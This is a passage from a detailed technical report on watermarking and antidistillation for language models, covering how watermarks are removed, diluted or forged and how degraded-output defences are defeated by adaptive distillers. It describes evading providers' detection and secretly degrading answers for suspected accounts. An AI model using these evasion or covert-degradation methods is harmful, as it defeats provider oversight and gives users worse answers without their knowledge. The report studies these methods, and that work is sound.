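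Pan and colleagues compared three ways of removing the watermark. In plain paraphrasing, another model rewrites the training data before the student is trained on it. Targeted paraphrasing also steers the rewriting model away from words that the watermark seems to make more likely. Neutralisation leaves the data unchanged and makes those words less likely when the trained student generates text. Targeted paraphrasing and neutralisation both rely on a rough estimate of which words the watermark affects, which the researchers inferred from how training had changed the student.

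The table shows the results for Llama-7B. The p-values are medians for 30,000 tokens of the student's text, with a one-token window. The two ability scores are averages over six versions of the watermark. MT-Bench rates open-ended answers out of 10, and ARC Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Student | Green list, p-value | SynthID-Text, p-value | MT-Bench | ARC Challenge |
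|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 2.6 | 41.8% |
| Trained on the marked data | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.1 | 45.1% |
| With plain paraphrasing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.015 | 3.2 | 42.6% |
| With targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 0.45 | 2.7 | 41.0% |
| With neutralisation | 0.012 | 0.044 | 4.0 | 45.2% |

Targeted paraphrasing removed the trace most completely, but the student lost nearly all of its gain on MT-Bench. Plain paraphrasing kept about a third of the gain and left strong evidence of the green list. Neutralisation kept 94% of the gain and took under four hours to prepare on eight GPUs, compared with 32 to 37 hours for rewriting the data. The rewriting model, Dipper, dates from 2023, so a better one might preserve more of the student's gain.

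Neutralisation does little harm because the watermark, unlike the student's knowledge, depends only on the last few tokens of the text. Pan and colleagues checked this with 1,000 passages ending in "the". The watermark had shifted the student's predictions in much the same way across all the passages, whereas the shifts from ordinary training varied by passage.

Pan and colleagues' figures suggest that some of the watermark survives neutralisation, although they conclude that it is removed thoroughly. For the green list in the table, the p-value fell from 0.10 at 10,000 tokens to 0.03 at 20,000 and 0.01 at 30,000, as it would with a small, steady excess of green tokens. If the excess held, the p-value would be about 0.00002 at 100,000 tokens. They also used the ordinary detectors, which are weaker than the tests that providers now have for student models.

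The method also works only while the distiller controls how the student generates text. It doesn't change the student's weights, so if the distiller publishes them, anyone can run the student without the correction.

A distiller can't easily tell whether an attempt to remove a watermark has worked. *MarkTune* (2025), a paper on watermarks built into a model's weights, says of distillation that nobody without the key can directly check whether the watermark is gone. It also says that making a watermark that fully resists further training is an open problem.

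### What later training does to the mark

The trace can also fade when nobody is trying to remove it. In the 2024 radioactivity experiments, Sander and colleagues took a student whose training data was 10% watermarked and fine-tuned it again on conversations written by people. The p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, so the evidence was much weaker but still strong.

Other experiments show heavier losses. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) proposes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models and compares it with a green-list watermark that two such models had learned by distillation. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text, the detector flagged the green list in only 17% and 19% of the two models' texts, at a threshold that flags about 1% of unmarked texts. The rates for the paper's own watermark were 60% and 66%, but a model's owner has to build it into the weights, so a provider can't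 add it to someone else's student.

A 17% detection rate is poor for checking a single essay, but a provider testing a model can pool many texts. If 17 of 100 independent texts cross a threshold that only 1% of unmarked texts would cross, the probability of that happening by chance is far below one in a billion. Gu and colleagues found earlier that further training removed the green list, but they scored texts one at a time, so they could have missed a weak remaining trace.

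The loss may also be uneven. According to *OpenStamp* (2026), another paper on watermarks for open models, fine-tuning on instructions can weaken a watermark in answers to instructions but leave it strong in general text. A provider that tested only the chatbot's answers could then miss a trace that is still clear when the model continues a news article.

Distillers and their users also change models without training them. They may quantise a model (store its weights with less precision), prune it (set some weights to zero) or merge it with another (combine the two models' weights). Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested learned watermarks against all of these changes and against fine-tuning. Most watermarks survived some of the changes, but none survived them all.

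Merging is a particular threat because it takes almost no effort and can dilute the watermark. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) proposes that the owner simulate merging while training the watermark into the model, so that the watermark survives it. This again requires control of the training, and a provider whose text ends up in someone else's student model controls only the text.

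Marks in a grader's scores seem to last longer. Li and colleagues skewed the scores to reward certain habits in the students, then trained the students further with either ordinary fine-tuning or unmarked reinforcement learning. The habits stayed roughly as strong after the reinforcement learning. After 1,024 steps of fine-tuning, wording habits, such as the choice between "So" and "Therefore", had weakened but not disappeared, while problem-solving habits, such as using coordinates in geometry problems, had hardly changed.

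Deliberate removal worked much better. The largest student's use of the preferred methods had originally risen by about 15 percentage points. Fine-tuning on examples that balanced the two forms of each habit cut this increase to 7.2 points after 2,048 steps, and reinforcement learning against the mark cut it to 1.8. Both approaches target the marked habits, so a real distiller would first have to identify them.

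The effect of reinforcement learning on a token watermark is much less clear. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning because developers of open models seldom used it at the time. It is now a standard step after distillation, so this is a large gap in the evidence.

### Mixing several teachers

A distiller may collect text from several providers, each with its own key. Pan and colleagues tried this with 100,000 pairs from each of two teachers. When the teachers had exactly opposite green lists, their biases cancelled out and the p-values rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 0.28 and 0.72. Real providers choose their keys independently, so this would almost never happen.

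A more realistic mixture combined one green-list teacher with one SynthID-Text teacher. Both watermarks became harder to detect, with the green-list p-value rising from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ and the SynthID-Text p-value from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. Dilution can explain most of this change, which Pan and colleagues describe as the watermarks colliding. Each teacher supplied half as much of the data as before, and if that halved the excess of favoured words, the p-values would have risen to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.0007.

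With more teachers and the same total amount of data, each watermark became harder to detect, while the student's MT-Bench scores stayed about the same. A distiller who uses many teachers for ordinary reasons, such as wanting varied data, therefore also gets some protection from every provider's test.

### Forging a watermark

A student that has learned a watermark writes marked text that the original provider doesn't control, so an investigator who relied on the watermark alone could blame the wrong company. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of Llama 2 trained to refuse harmful requests. They collected its watermarked answers, left out the refusals and fine-tuned another model, Alpaca-7B, on the rest. The student gave harmful answers to 71% of the test questions, and the original model gave none. When tested for the original model's watermark, the student's harmful answers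 had a median p-value of 0.002, at a median length of 593 tokens.

The forger doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works. *DITTO* (2025) describes a stronger attack that isolates the pattern a student has inherited and adds it to another model's output.

In tests, a model could show a faint trace of Claude's key even if its developer never used Claude. This could happen if another company distilled Claude and published the student, and the developer then trained on the student's text. A forger could also plant marked text in a public dataset to make an innocent developer's model look distilled, but the planted text would have to make up a large enough share of the training data for the trace to show.

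### Picking up the mark by accident

Since August 2026, ordinary use of Claude has been adding watermarked text to the web. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude generates every word, while light proofreading leaves few words for the watermark to affect. Axios says that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could watermark those documents. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the watermark also covers text from Claude Code, so it can spread through comments and documentation in public software.

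A developer might also pay people to write training data and receive marked text instead. Sander and colleagues cite research showing that crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, sometimes used ChatGPT for them.

When a model is trained on marked text by accident, the provider would not normally have the student's training texts. In the experiments described earlier, a provider without those texts could detect a strong green list when about 5% of the training text was marked if it had the student's weights, and when about 10% was marked if it had only the student's answers. TextSeal could not be detected from the answers at 10%.

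With access to the weights, doubling the green-list share from 5% to 10% roughly doubled the distance from chance, measured in standard deviations. If the distance stays proportional to the share, a 1% share would give a p-value of about 0.2 with the 225,000 tokens that Sander and colleagues scored. Reaching a p-value of 10⁻⁵ would take about 6.5 million tokens at a 1% share and about 650 million at 0.1%. These estimates may be too low, since they found that scoring more tokens helped little beyond a certain point.

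Claude's watermark is distortion-free like TextSeal and may use a longer window, so detecting it could require an even larger share of marked text in the training data. A few marked pages in a large training set should therefore have no visible effect.

The experiments can't settle the question, however, because they all used fine-tuning on small datasets. A large model is first trained on trillions of tokens of web text. If 0.1% of ten trillion tokens carried the trace, that would be ten billion tokens, while the students in the 2024 experiments were trained on about 14 million in total. With so many examples, a large model could learn patterns that a small student misses, including those from longer windows.

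But the pattern it would learn is diluted. In the earlier weather example, the watermark raised the teacher's use of "overcast" after "cold and" from 60% to 92%. If only 0.1% of the relevant sentences carry the watermark, the overall rate is 60.03%, so even a model that learned this rate perfectly would be very hard to tell from an unmarked one.

The overall share of web text that is marked can also be misleading, because marked text is likely to cluster. It might make up a tiny part of the web but a third of recent press releases translated into a particular language. A provider that tested a model on such text could find a clear trace from accidental exposure alone. There also seems to be no public estimate of how much web text now carries Claude's watermark.

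### What a low p-value supports

A tiny p-value is evidence that the student's output is related to the provider's key, but it carries no information about how the marked text reached the student. A provider that accuses a distiller usually wants to make four separate claims:

| Claim | Support from a low p-value | Other evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| The student trained on text marked with this key | Strong | Checks that the key gives no false alarms on other models |
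| The provider's own model wrote that text | Partial | Grounds for ruling out forgery and text from another student |
| The distiller collected the text directly | Weak | Account records, payment details, timing |
| Collecting or using it broke the terms or the law | None | The terms in force, proof of who accepted them, the relevant law |

For the first claim, Anthropic has an unusually good set of controls in models that finished training before August 2026. These models can't have learned Claude's watermark, so a positive test on any of them is a false positive.

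Newer models from other developers can help assess the second and third claims. If they were all trained on much the same web data, accidental exposure should leave traces of similar strength in many of them. If the suspect model's trace is far stronger than theirs, it probably came from a more concentrated source, though that source could still be a public dataset or another company's student model.

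How clearly a trace identifies the copier also depends on who receives the marked text. Anthropic puts one watermark on all its output, so marked text can reach a student model by many routes. If a provider instead used the fingerprint proposed by Xu and colleagues only when responding to suspicious requests, ordinary customers should put very little marked text on the web. Finding the fingerprint in a student would then point much more directly to the suspected accounts.

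The fourth claim depends on documents such as terms of service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, as excerpted by Pan and colleagues, forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models, but a developer who found the outputs in a public dataset may never have accepted those terms. Anthropic says that the watermark doesn't show who owns a text or change a customer's rights.

Public accusations have so far relied on evidence other than these traces. Anthropic's case in February, for example, used account and network records. That month, Xu and colleagues wrote that companies had no statistically sound way to support such accusations. Better tests have appeared since, but it is unclear how a court or regulator would treat them.

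### Positive and negative results

A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. In Chang and colleagues' experiments with a three-token window, ranking the real key against decoys detected 45% of marked students at a threshold of 0.1%. Suppose a provider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a suspect trained on marked text. At those rates, a positive result raises the probability to 99.8%, while a negative one lowers it only to about 36%.

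The 99.8% applies only to whether the suspect trained on marked text. Suppose the provider wants to know whether the suspect collected that text directly, and 5% of models that didn't collect it directly have absorbed enough by accident to test positive. If direct collection was as likely as not before the test, a positive result raises its probability to 90%. If only one suspect in ten collected the text directly, a positive result raises the probability to 50%. A smaller p-value can't rule out accidental exposure, because models exposed by accident carry a real trace.

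A negative result has many possible explanations. The student may never have trained on the provider's text, or may have trained only on text that predates the watermark. It may have learned mostly from code, from answers sampled at a low temperature or from a mixture of teachers. The distiller may have paraphrased the data or neutralised the mark, or the provider may have tested the wrong subject. A provider with the student's weights can rule out some of these by testing several kinds of text, but one that sees only a few thousand chatbot answers can rule out very little.

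## Can altered outputs make a student learn less?

In antidistillation, a provider tries to alter its model's outputs so that a student trained on them performs worse, while users still get useful answers. A watermark or fingerprint, by contrast, helps the provider only after the copying has happened.

Researchers first tried this with image classifiers. In the earlier example of a cat that looks rather like a fox, the student learned something from the smaller probabilities that it could not learn from the label, so the early defences corrupted those probabilities. Some methods from 2019 and 2020 slightly changed a finished classifier's predictions before returning them. *Undistillable* (2021) instead trained a classifier, the "nasty teacher", to keep the correct class most probable while making its other probabilities as different as possible from those of an ordinary classifier.

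Later work overcame these defences. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) improved what students learned from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63% in *Distilling the Undistillable*. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) tested both kinds of defence and found that students could still learn from all the protected classifiers. The early methods also act on probabilities, which few chatbot APIs now return, so a provider that serves only text has to change the words instead.

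### Choosing tokens that harm the student

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed the method against which most later work compares itself. For each possible next token, the software estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, then makes the more harmful tokens more likely. For this estimate, it again relies on a proxy student. The probability of choosing token t is proportional to:

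exp(log p(t) ÷ τ + λ × Δ(t))

Here p(t) is the teacher's probability for the token, τ is the temperature, Δ(t) is the estimated harm, and λ is the weight given to that harm. When λ is zero, this is ordinary sampling. The first term favours tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, but the harm term can outweigh it if λ is large enough.

The estimate starts from a loss, ℓ, that measures how badly the proxy does on whatever the provider wants to protect, such as a set of worked mathematics problems. The derivation has three steps:

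1. As in antidistillation fingerprinting, an inner product of two gradients gives the effect of a very small training step on token t. Here the gradients are ∇ℓ and ∇log q(t), where q(t) is the proxy's probability for the token. Their inner product is a directional derivative, the rate at which the loss changes as the weights move in the direction that makes t more likely. The provider can compute ∇ℓ once and store it, but it would still need the other gradient for every token.
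2. An inner product is the same in either order. The same number is therefore also the rate at which log q(t) changes as the weights move along ∇ℓ, the direction that makes the proxy worse at the protected tasks.
3. The provider makes a second copy of the proxy, moves its weights a small distance ε in that direction, and compares the two:

Δ(t) ≈ (log probability under the worse copy − log probability under the proxy) ÷ ε

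This last step is called a finite difference. One run of each proxy gives the log probabilities of every token at once, so the estimate takes two forward passes per word. In effect, the method boosts the tokens that a slightly worse model would be more likely to produce.

Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. The proxy gives them 30% and 20%, and the worse copy gives them 29.97% and 20.04%. With ε = 0.0001, the value Savani and colleagues used, Δ is about −10 for the first token and +20 for the second. If λ is 0.05, the second token's probability rises from 40% to 75%.

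### How much accuracy the teacher gives up

Savani and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K's grade-school problems and on MATH, a harder set. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the proxy a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The proxy and student came from different model families, so the harm did not depend on guessing the distiller's model correctly.

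Any provider can make its text worse for training by adding noise, most simply by raising the temperature. When Savani and colleagues did this, the student's accuracy fell below its level before distillation only once the teacher was down to solving 20% of the problems. With antidistillation sampling, the student fell below that level while the teacher still solved 70%.

They also tried a second kind of noise, which shuffles antidistillation sampling's adjustments among the tokens and flips their signs at random. The disturbance is just as large but no longer aimed at the student. They call this a strong baseline, so comparing antidistillation sampling with temperature alone may overstate how much the aiming adds.

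Libon and colleagues report that on GSM8K, the student's accuracy falls by roughly 40% when the teacher's falls by 20%. That is a far better trade-off than temperature achieves, but the teacher's loss is still large. In other tests, the same teacher solves about 89% of these problems without a defence. A 20% loss would bring that down to about 70%, so the teacher would get about 30 problems in every 100 wrong instead of 11.

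The teacher may lose even more accuracy than this. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, ran antidistillation sampling with the same teacher and proxy. At a λ of 0.08, the teacher's accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 53.8% on MATH, but from 88.9% to 38.6% on GSM8K. Libon and colleagues report at least 70% on GSM8K for every λ up to 0.107. The two groups may have extracted the final answers differently, but a provider could not rely on a setting whose effect on the teacher's accuracy varies this much between tests.

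### Changing the teacher's probabilities in advance

A provider can avoid running a proxy for every word by training the defence into the teacher. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrain only the teacher's final layer, which turns its internal calculations into logits. The training minimises:

ordinary training loss − λ × divergence from the proxy

The first part keeps the teacher's answers correct. The second part rewards the teacher for giving next-token probabilities unlike those of a small proxy student. This second part applies only to the reasoning, so it puts no direct pressure on the final answer. The retraining took 100 steps. A provider could keep both versions of the final layer and use the defensive one only for suspicious accounts.

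The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after defensive training on GSM8K alone.

| Test | Teacher, 7 billion parameters | Llama student, 1 billion | Gemma student, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC (science questions) | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

The students did worse than the comparison student even on subjects that the defensive training did not cover. The paper describes the comparison student in one place as the student before any distillation and in another as a student of the undefended teacher, so it is unclear whether distillation made the students worse or only improved them less. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that DOGe lowered student performance by only 4.38%.

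DOGe is also sensitive to λ. At a third of the standard value, it gave only modest protection, and at about three times that value, the performance of both teacher and student fell to nearly zero. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that students learn well from text resembling what a small model would already write, and so learn badly from anything else. This can't hold in general, because a student would learn nothing from a teacher that writes exactly as it does.

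Training can also make a teacher easier to distill, which a provider might want for its own small models. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) adjusts teachers to be either harder or easier to distill.

Some distillers can see a model's logits as well as its text. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider an API that returns logits in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*. They measure what a student could gain from the logits using conditional mutual information, which is how much the logits reveal about the preceding text beyond what the correct next token reveals. This quantity would be zero if the logits carried no information except which token was correct.

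One defence multiplies the model's logits by a matrix before returning them. The matrix is trained to keep the correct token likely while making the altered logits push a surrogate student's weights in a different direction than the original logits would. By the end of training, the two directions were about 100 degrees apart, so the altered logits pushed the student slightly backward.

Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the logits by a matrix never increases the conditional mutual information, but their theorem does not show that it falls. An invertible matrix leaves it unchanged, since anyone who knew the matrix could recover the original logits, and a matrix of the kind they use is almost always invertible. Any protection therefore has to come from making the information harder for ordinary training to use.

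The measured effect was moderate, with students other than the surrogate dropping an average of 4.5 percentage points on GSM8K and 5.6 on 500 MATH problems. The teacher's accuracy on those MATH problems fell from 53.8% to 50.4%, so the students lost less than two points for each point the teacher lost. The students also trained on correct human-written solutions, which limited the harm. One 3-billion-parameter student scored 49.4% when trained on those solutions alone, 50.8% with the original logits added, and 44.0% with the altered logits added. A distiller in that position would do better to ignore the logits, so the defence would have worked.

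### Rewriting the reasoning afterward

The provider can also let the teacher finish, then edit only the reasoning and keep the final answer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called PART, which makes two changes that should matter more to a student model than to a human reader.

The first change removes the teacher's self-talk, such as "Hmm" and "Wait". As in the earlier weather example, the words to which a student assigns the lowest probability change its weights the most. Ding and colleagues found that self-talk remained harder for students to predict than the teacher's other words throughout training. It therefore has an outsized effect on what the student learns, even though it contains little information about the problem.

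The second change puts each intermediate conclusion before the working that supports it. People can follow this order easily, and mathematicians often use it when they state a lemma before its proof. But a language model writes in order and can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so a student that learns this order has to produce each conclusion before working it out.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters can make both changes with about 4% more computation. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students on about 17,000 reasoning traces and averaged the students' scores on tests of mathematics, coding and science.

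| Student | Original traces | PART traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| 7 billion | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| 32 billion | 69.8 | 63.7 |

The 32-billion-parameter student, the largest in any of these experiments, lost about 6 points, but a student that scores 64 instead of 70 is still useful to a distiller. Training on more altered data did not make up for the loss. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on 114,000 traces from a PART version of a second, larger dataset averaged 43.6, less than the same student had achieved with 17,000 unaltered traces.

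*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, also the source of the secret associations described earlier, reports much larger losses. In this method, an assistant model rewrites the reasoning according to a prompt. To choose the prompt, the researchers had another model propose candidates, trained three proxy students on the text produced with each candidate, and kept the prompts that lowered the students' accuracy most. With the best prompt, the assistant model is told to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" meant to obscure the reasoning for non-specialists.

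The table shows the students' accuracy on GSM8K. In the last column, the students trained on final answers without any reasoning.

| Student | Original reasoning | Rewritten reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

The rewritten reasoning helped these students little more than no reasoning at all. It was also far less useful than the human-written GSM8K solutions, which a distiller could get for free. Fang and colleagues report 58.8% for the same Qwen model after training on those solutions.

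The teacher's own accuracy rose by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH because the rewriting model, with 120 billion parameters, corrected mistakes by a teacher with 7 billion. A provider protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting, so comparisons where the rewriter is the same size as the teacher are fairer. With 7 billion parameters for both, the Llama student's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 30.2%, while the teacher's fell from 88.8% to 88.1%. With 120 billion for both, the student's fell from 54.5% to 19.9% and the teacher's hardly changed.

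Asking the teacher to reason in this obscure style from the start had almost no effect. Students trained on those traces stayed within 3% of students trained on the original traces. The paper concludes that the two stages matter, first producing good reasoning and then deliberately damaging it. The small teacher may also have followed the instruction less faithfully than the large rewriter did.

### Removing a few important sentences

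A distiller can filter out text that looks damaged, so Hartman and colleagues consider only edits that stay close to the original text and look for the one that harms the student most. Their method, TARS, deletes a few sentences and leaves the rest unchanged.

TARS looks for thought anchors, sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that link each word to earlier ones, repeatedly focus on the same few sentences. TARS scores each sentence by how much attention it gets from these heads. It then deletes up to a set number of sentences, starting with those that express doubt, then those that plan, then those that check earlier work. It never deletes the problem statement or the final answer, and it needs no proxy.

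Hartman and colleagues first checked whether students pick up the teacher's anchors. On MATH, the overlap between the teacher's five highest-scoring sentences and the student's rose from 0.33 before distillation to 0.41 afterward, where 1 is a perfect match. This modest increase fits the idea that a student learns which sentences to focus on as well as what to write. Across several students and tests, deleting more anchors lowered the student's accuracy further.

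PART and TARS both remove the teacher's hesitations and self-checks. In a typical DOGe trace, the teacher adds doubtful words and unnecessary checks. If both removing and adding these harms students, the useful signal is probably the timing of the hesitations, which too few or too many would obscure.

### What honest customers lose

PART and TARS leave the teacher's final answer unchanged, so measuring its accuracy cannot show whether they make its outputs worse for customers. Any harm would be in the reasoning that customers read.

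Accuracy can also hide damage from antidistillation sampling. In these tests, the software lets the teacher reason freely, then adds a prompt for the final answer and collects a few more tokens, so a correct answer can follow unreadable text. Savani and colleagues publish an example from a setting with about 71% accuracy. The teacher's response to a question about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber", states that the teacher can only help with requests in a software protocol, and then works out the sales correctly. At a weaker setting, with 82% accuracy, the sample is readable apart from a stray reference to "Stingy Betty". *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling can also make the teacher switch languages partway through an answer to an English question.

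The trace-rewriting paper had a judge model score 150 MATH solutions from 1 to 5.

| Reasoning | Coherence | Naturalness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.97 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Rewritten in technical language | 3.90 | 3.86 | 3.73 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 3.12 | 2.31 | 2.66 |
| DOGe | 2.91 | 2.03 | 2.26 |

Perplexity, which is easier to compute, would not have revealed this. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and a low value is usually a sign of fluent writing. DOGe's traces had lower perplexity than the originals because they were repetitive and therefore easy to predict. In DOGe's own evaluation, which used 30 samples per test, a different judge model rated between 19% and 31% of the traces as unnatural. The paper gives no figure for the undefended teacher.

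The good scores for technical rewriting also call for caution. The winning prompt is an instruction to write text that non-specialists will find hard to follow, but the judge is a large language model, which is a poor stand-in for a non-specialist. The paper includes no tests with human readers. A customer who wants to know why an answer is right could find the explanation useless even though the judge gave it 3.73 for readability.

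The more reasoning TARS deletes, the worse the remaining explanation becomes. On MATH, the judge's average score fell from 4.62 for the original reasoning to 4.34 after up to 5 deletions, 3.00 after 20 and 2.56 after 30. GSM8K solutions are shorter, and their scores fell further, from 4.89 to 3.12 after 10 deletions and 1.06 after 30. Hartman and colleagues write that the trade-off between teacher and student accuracy disappears under TARS, but these scores suggest that student accuracy now trades off against the quality of the explanation. At the higher deletion settings, the provider is close to withholding the reasoning altogether.

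PART has the best evidence from human readers. Thirty-one participants compared pairs of traces, and most judged the PART version about as informative as the original. They clearly preferred it to a summary. A text-matching test found 91% of the original passages in the PART version and 18% in the summary. However, the participants only rated how informative a trace seemed and did not have to use it to find a mistake.

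The strongest argument for these defences is that customers of a provider that shows only summaries would get more from a mildly altered full trace than they have now. The argument is much weaker for a provider that shows everything, and it does not apply to a method that makes the answers themselves wrong.

A provider can limit the harm by altering only the answers it sends to suspected distillers, as the US agencies recommended in September. Fewer people then get worse answers, but many of them may be innocent. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the honest ones. The provider would degrade answers for 900 distilling accounts and 9,990 honest ones.

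The effect on those customers depends on the method. Under antidistillation sampling at the 70% setting, they would get nearly three times as many wrong answers to simple mathematics problems, while under PART they would get the same answers with the reasoning in a different order. If the provider kept the change secret, as the agencies advise, a wrongly suspected customer would have no reason to complain and the provider would be unlikely to discover its mistake. None of these papers measures the harm to such customers.

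## Do these defences hold when the distiller adapts?

In most of the experiments on weakening students, the distiller asks each question once and trains on the unedited replies. A company building a competitive model has good reason to also clean the text, ask again when an answer is poor, and keep training the student afterward. In 2026, several research groups tested the defences against distillers who take these steps.

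### Defences that fail without any adaptation

Some defences do little even against the simplest distiller. For DistillGuard, Jiang applied nine defence settings to the same 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each altered set. The table shows the strongest setting of each kind of defence. The last column gives the accuracy of the altered answers a customer would receive.

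| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, code | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that did much damage to the student, and it did so only in mathematics. The differences in coding are too small to interpret, since 2.4 percentage points is four problems out of 164.

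The teacher's score of 12.6% is odd, because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change its final answer. The deletion step probably also removed or corrupted many of the answers. If so, part of the student's decline came from bad answers, and the result overstates what a provider would gain by withholding reasoning alone.

The other defences may look weaker here than they would elsewhere, because the student was already a capable chat model from the same family as its teacher and may have had little left to learn. Jiang also did not test antidistillation sampling, which makes the teacher favour words that should worsen a student trained on them.

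### Cleaning the text and asking again

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether a defence works without first saying what the distiller can do. They describe a distiller by three things:

- **Query budget:** the total number of requests it can make.
- **Data budget:** the number of different prompts it has.
- **Interface profile:** what the API allows, such as changing the temperature, seeing token probabilities or writing the first words of the model's answer.

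They treat everything the distiller does on its own computers as free, because the provider can't limit it.

The original test of antidistillation sampling used 5,231 grade-school problems, with one request per problem. Libon and colleagues kept the same models and problems but changed the assumptions about the distiller. They focused on five settings at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems, because a weaker teacher would be of little use to customers.

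The first change was to delete repeated passages from the collected text. Under antidistillation sampling, the teacher often repeats a meaningless phrase until it reaches the length limit, and simple software can find and remove the repetition. The defence's most impressive result had been to push students below their accuracy before distillation, but this cleaning raised the student above that level at all five settings and needed no extra requests. When another model also removed stray words, the student lost only about one point for each point the teacher lost.

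In a further test, the distiller could ask again, up to twice, when an answer was wrong. This hardly helped when the total number of requests was fixed, because each retry took a request away from a new problem. With twice as many requests as problems, the student's accuracy at the three weakest settings almost returned to its level without the defence.

To decide how many retries to allow, Libon and colleagues propose a matched-utility budget:

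requests allowed = number of prompts × average requests an honest user needs to get a correct answer

A defence that spoils answers also forces honest users to retry, so a fair test should let the distiller retry as often. The distiller therefore gets more requests when the perturbation is stronger. Suppose the teacher solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. An honest user then needs an average of 1.1 attempts per problem for the first half and 2 for the second, or about 1.56 overall. A distiller with 5,231 problems would get about 8,100 requests.

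At the stronger of the five settings, this budget brought the student close to full recovery. Libon and colleagues estimated those results by interpolating between the budgets they tested. They left out problems the teacher failed to solve in 16 attempts, so the budget actually needed would be larger. Retrying helped little when the perturbations were strong enough to ruin most of the teacher's answers, but a provider could hardly sell a model whose answers were that bad.

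The budget makes most sense where people can recognise a wrong answer, as with GSM8K, which comes with an answer key, or code, which programmers can test. A customer who asks for a legal memo may not notice a mistake and so would never retry, and a distiller collecting memos could not easily tell which ones to request again.

The last change was to use prefill, a feature of some APIs that lets a customer write the beginning of the model's answer. Supplying a single ordinary opening word raised the student's accuracy by about five more percentage points. A sensible first word makes the rest of the answer more predictable, and antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's top choice less often when the teacher is more certain.

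Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offers it. Anthropic has since restricted another feature, this time explicitly to hinder distillation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, new API accounts on several recent models can no longer edit the messages, tools or instructions around a record of Claude's reasoning partway through a conversation. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction covers all accounts. Anthropic acknowledges legitimate uses for such editing and offers other ways to do some of it.

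### Giving the better answers more weight

A distiller can also recover much of the loss without cleaning the text or sending any more requests. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat the problem as a game in which the provider alters the outputs within some limit on quality, and the distiller then chooses how much to learn from each one. The student's best response is to weight each answer as follows:

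weight = exp(η × v) ÷ sum of exp(η × v) over the answers in the batch

Here v estimates how much training on an answer would improve the student at the target task, and η sets how strongly the student favours answers with higher v. If η is 1, three answers with v of 1, 0 and −1 get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. The student computes v with the same kind of gradient comparison that antidistillation sampling uses to find words that harm a student's training, so the provider's method also helps the distiller undo the damage.

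Allouah and colleagues also derive a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts, from the same game. At each word, the software combines the teacher's probability with that of a small proxy student:

new probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1 − γ) × (proxy's probability)^γ

If there are two candidate words, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 80% while the proxy gives it 40%, the γ of 0.65 used on GSM8K lowers that word's probability to about 56%. The teacher therefore loses some of its advantage wherever its predictions are better than the proxy's. The table shows the GSM8K results, averaged over three runs.

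| Defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Student that reweights | Time to generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

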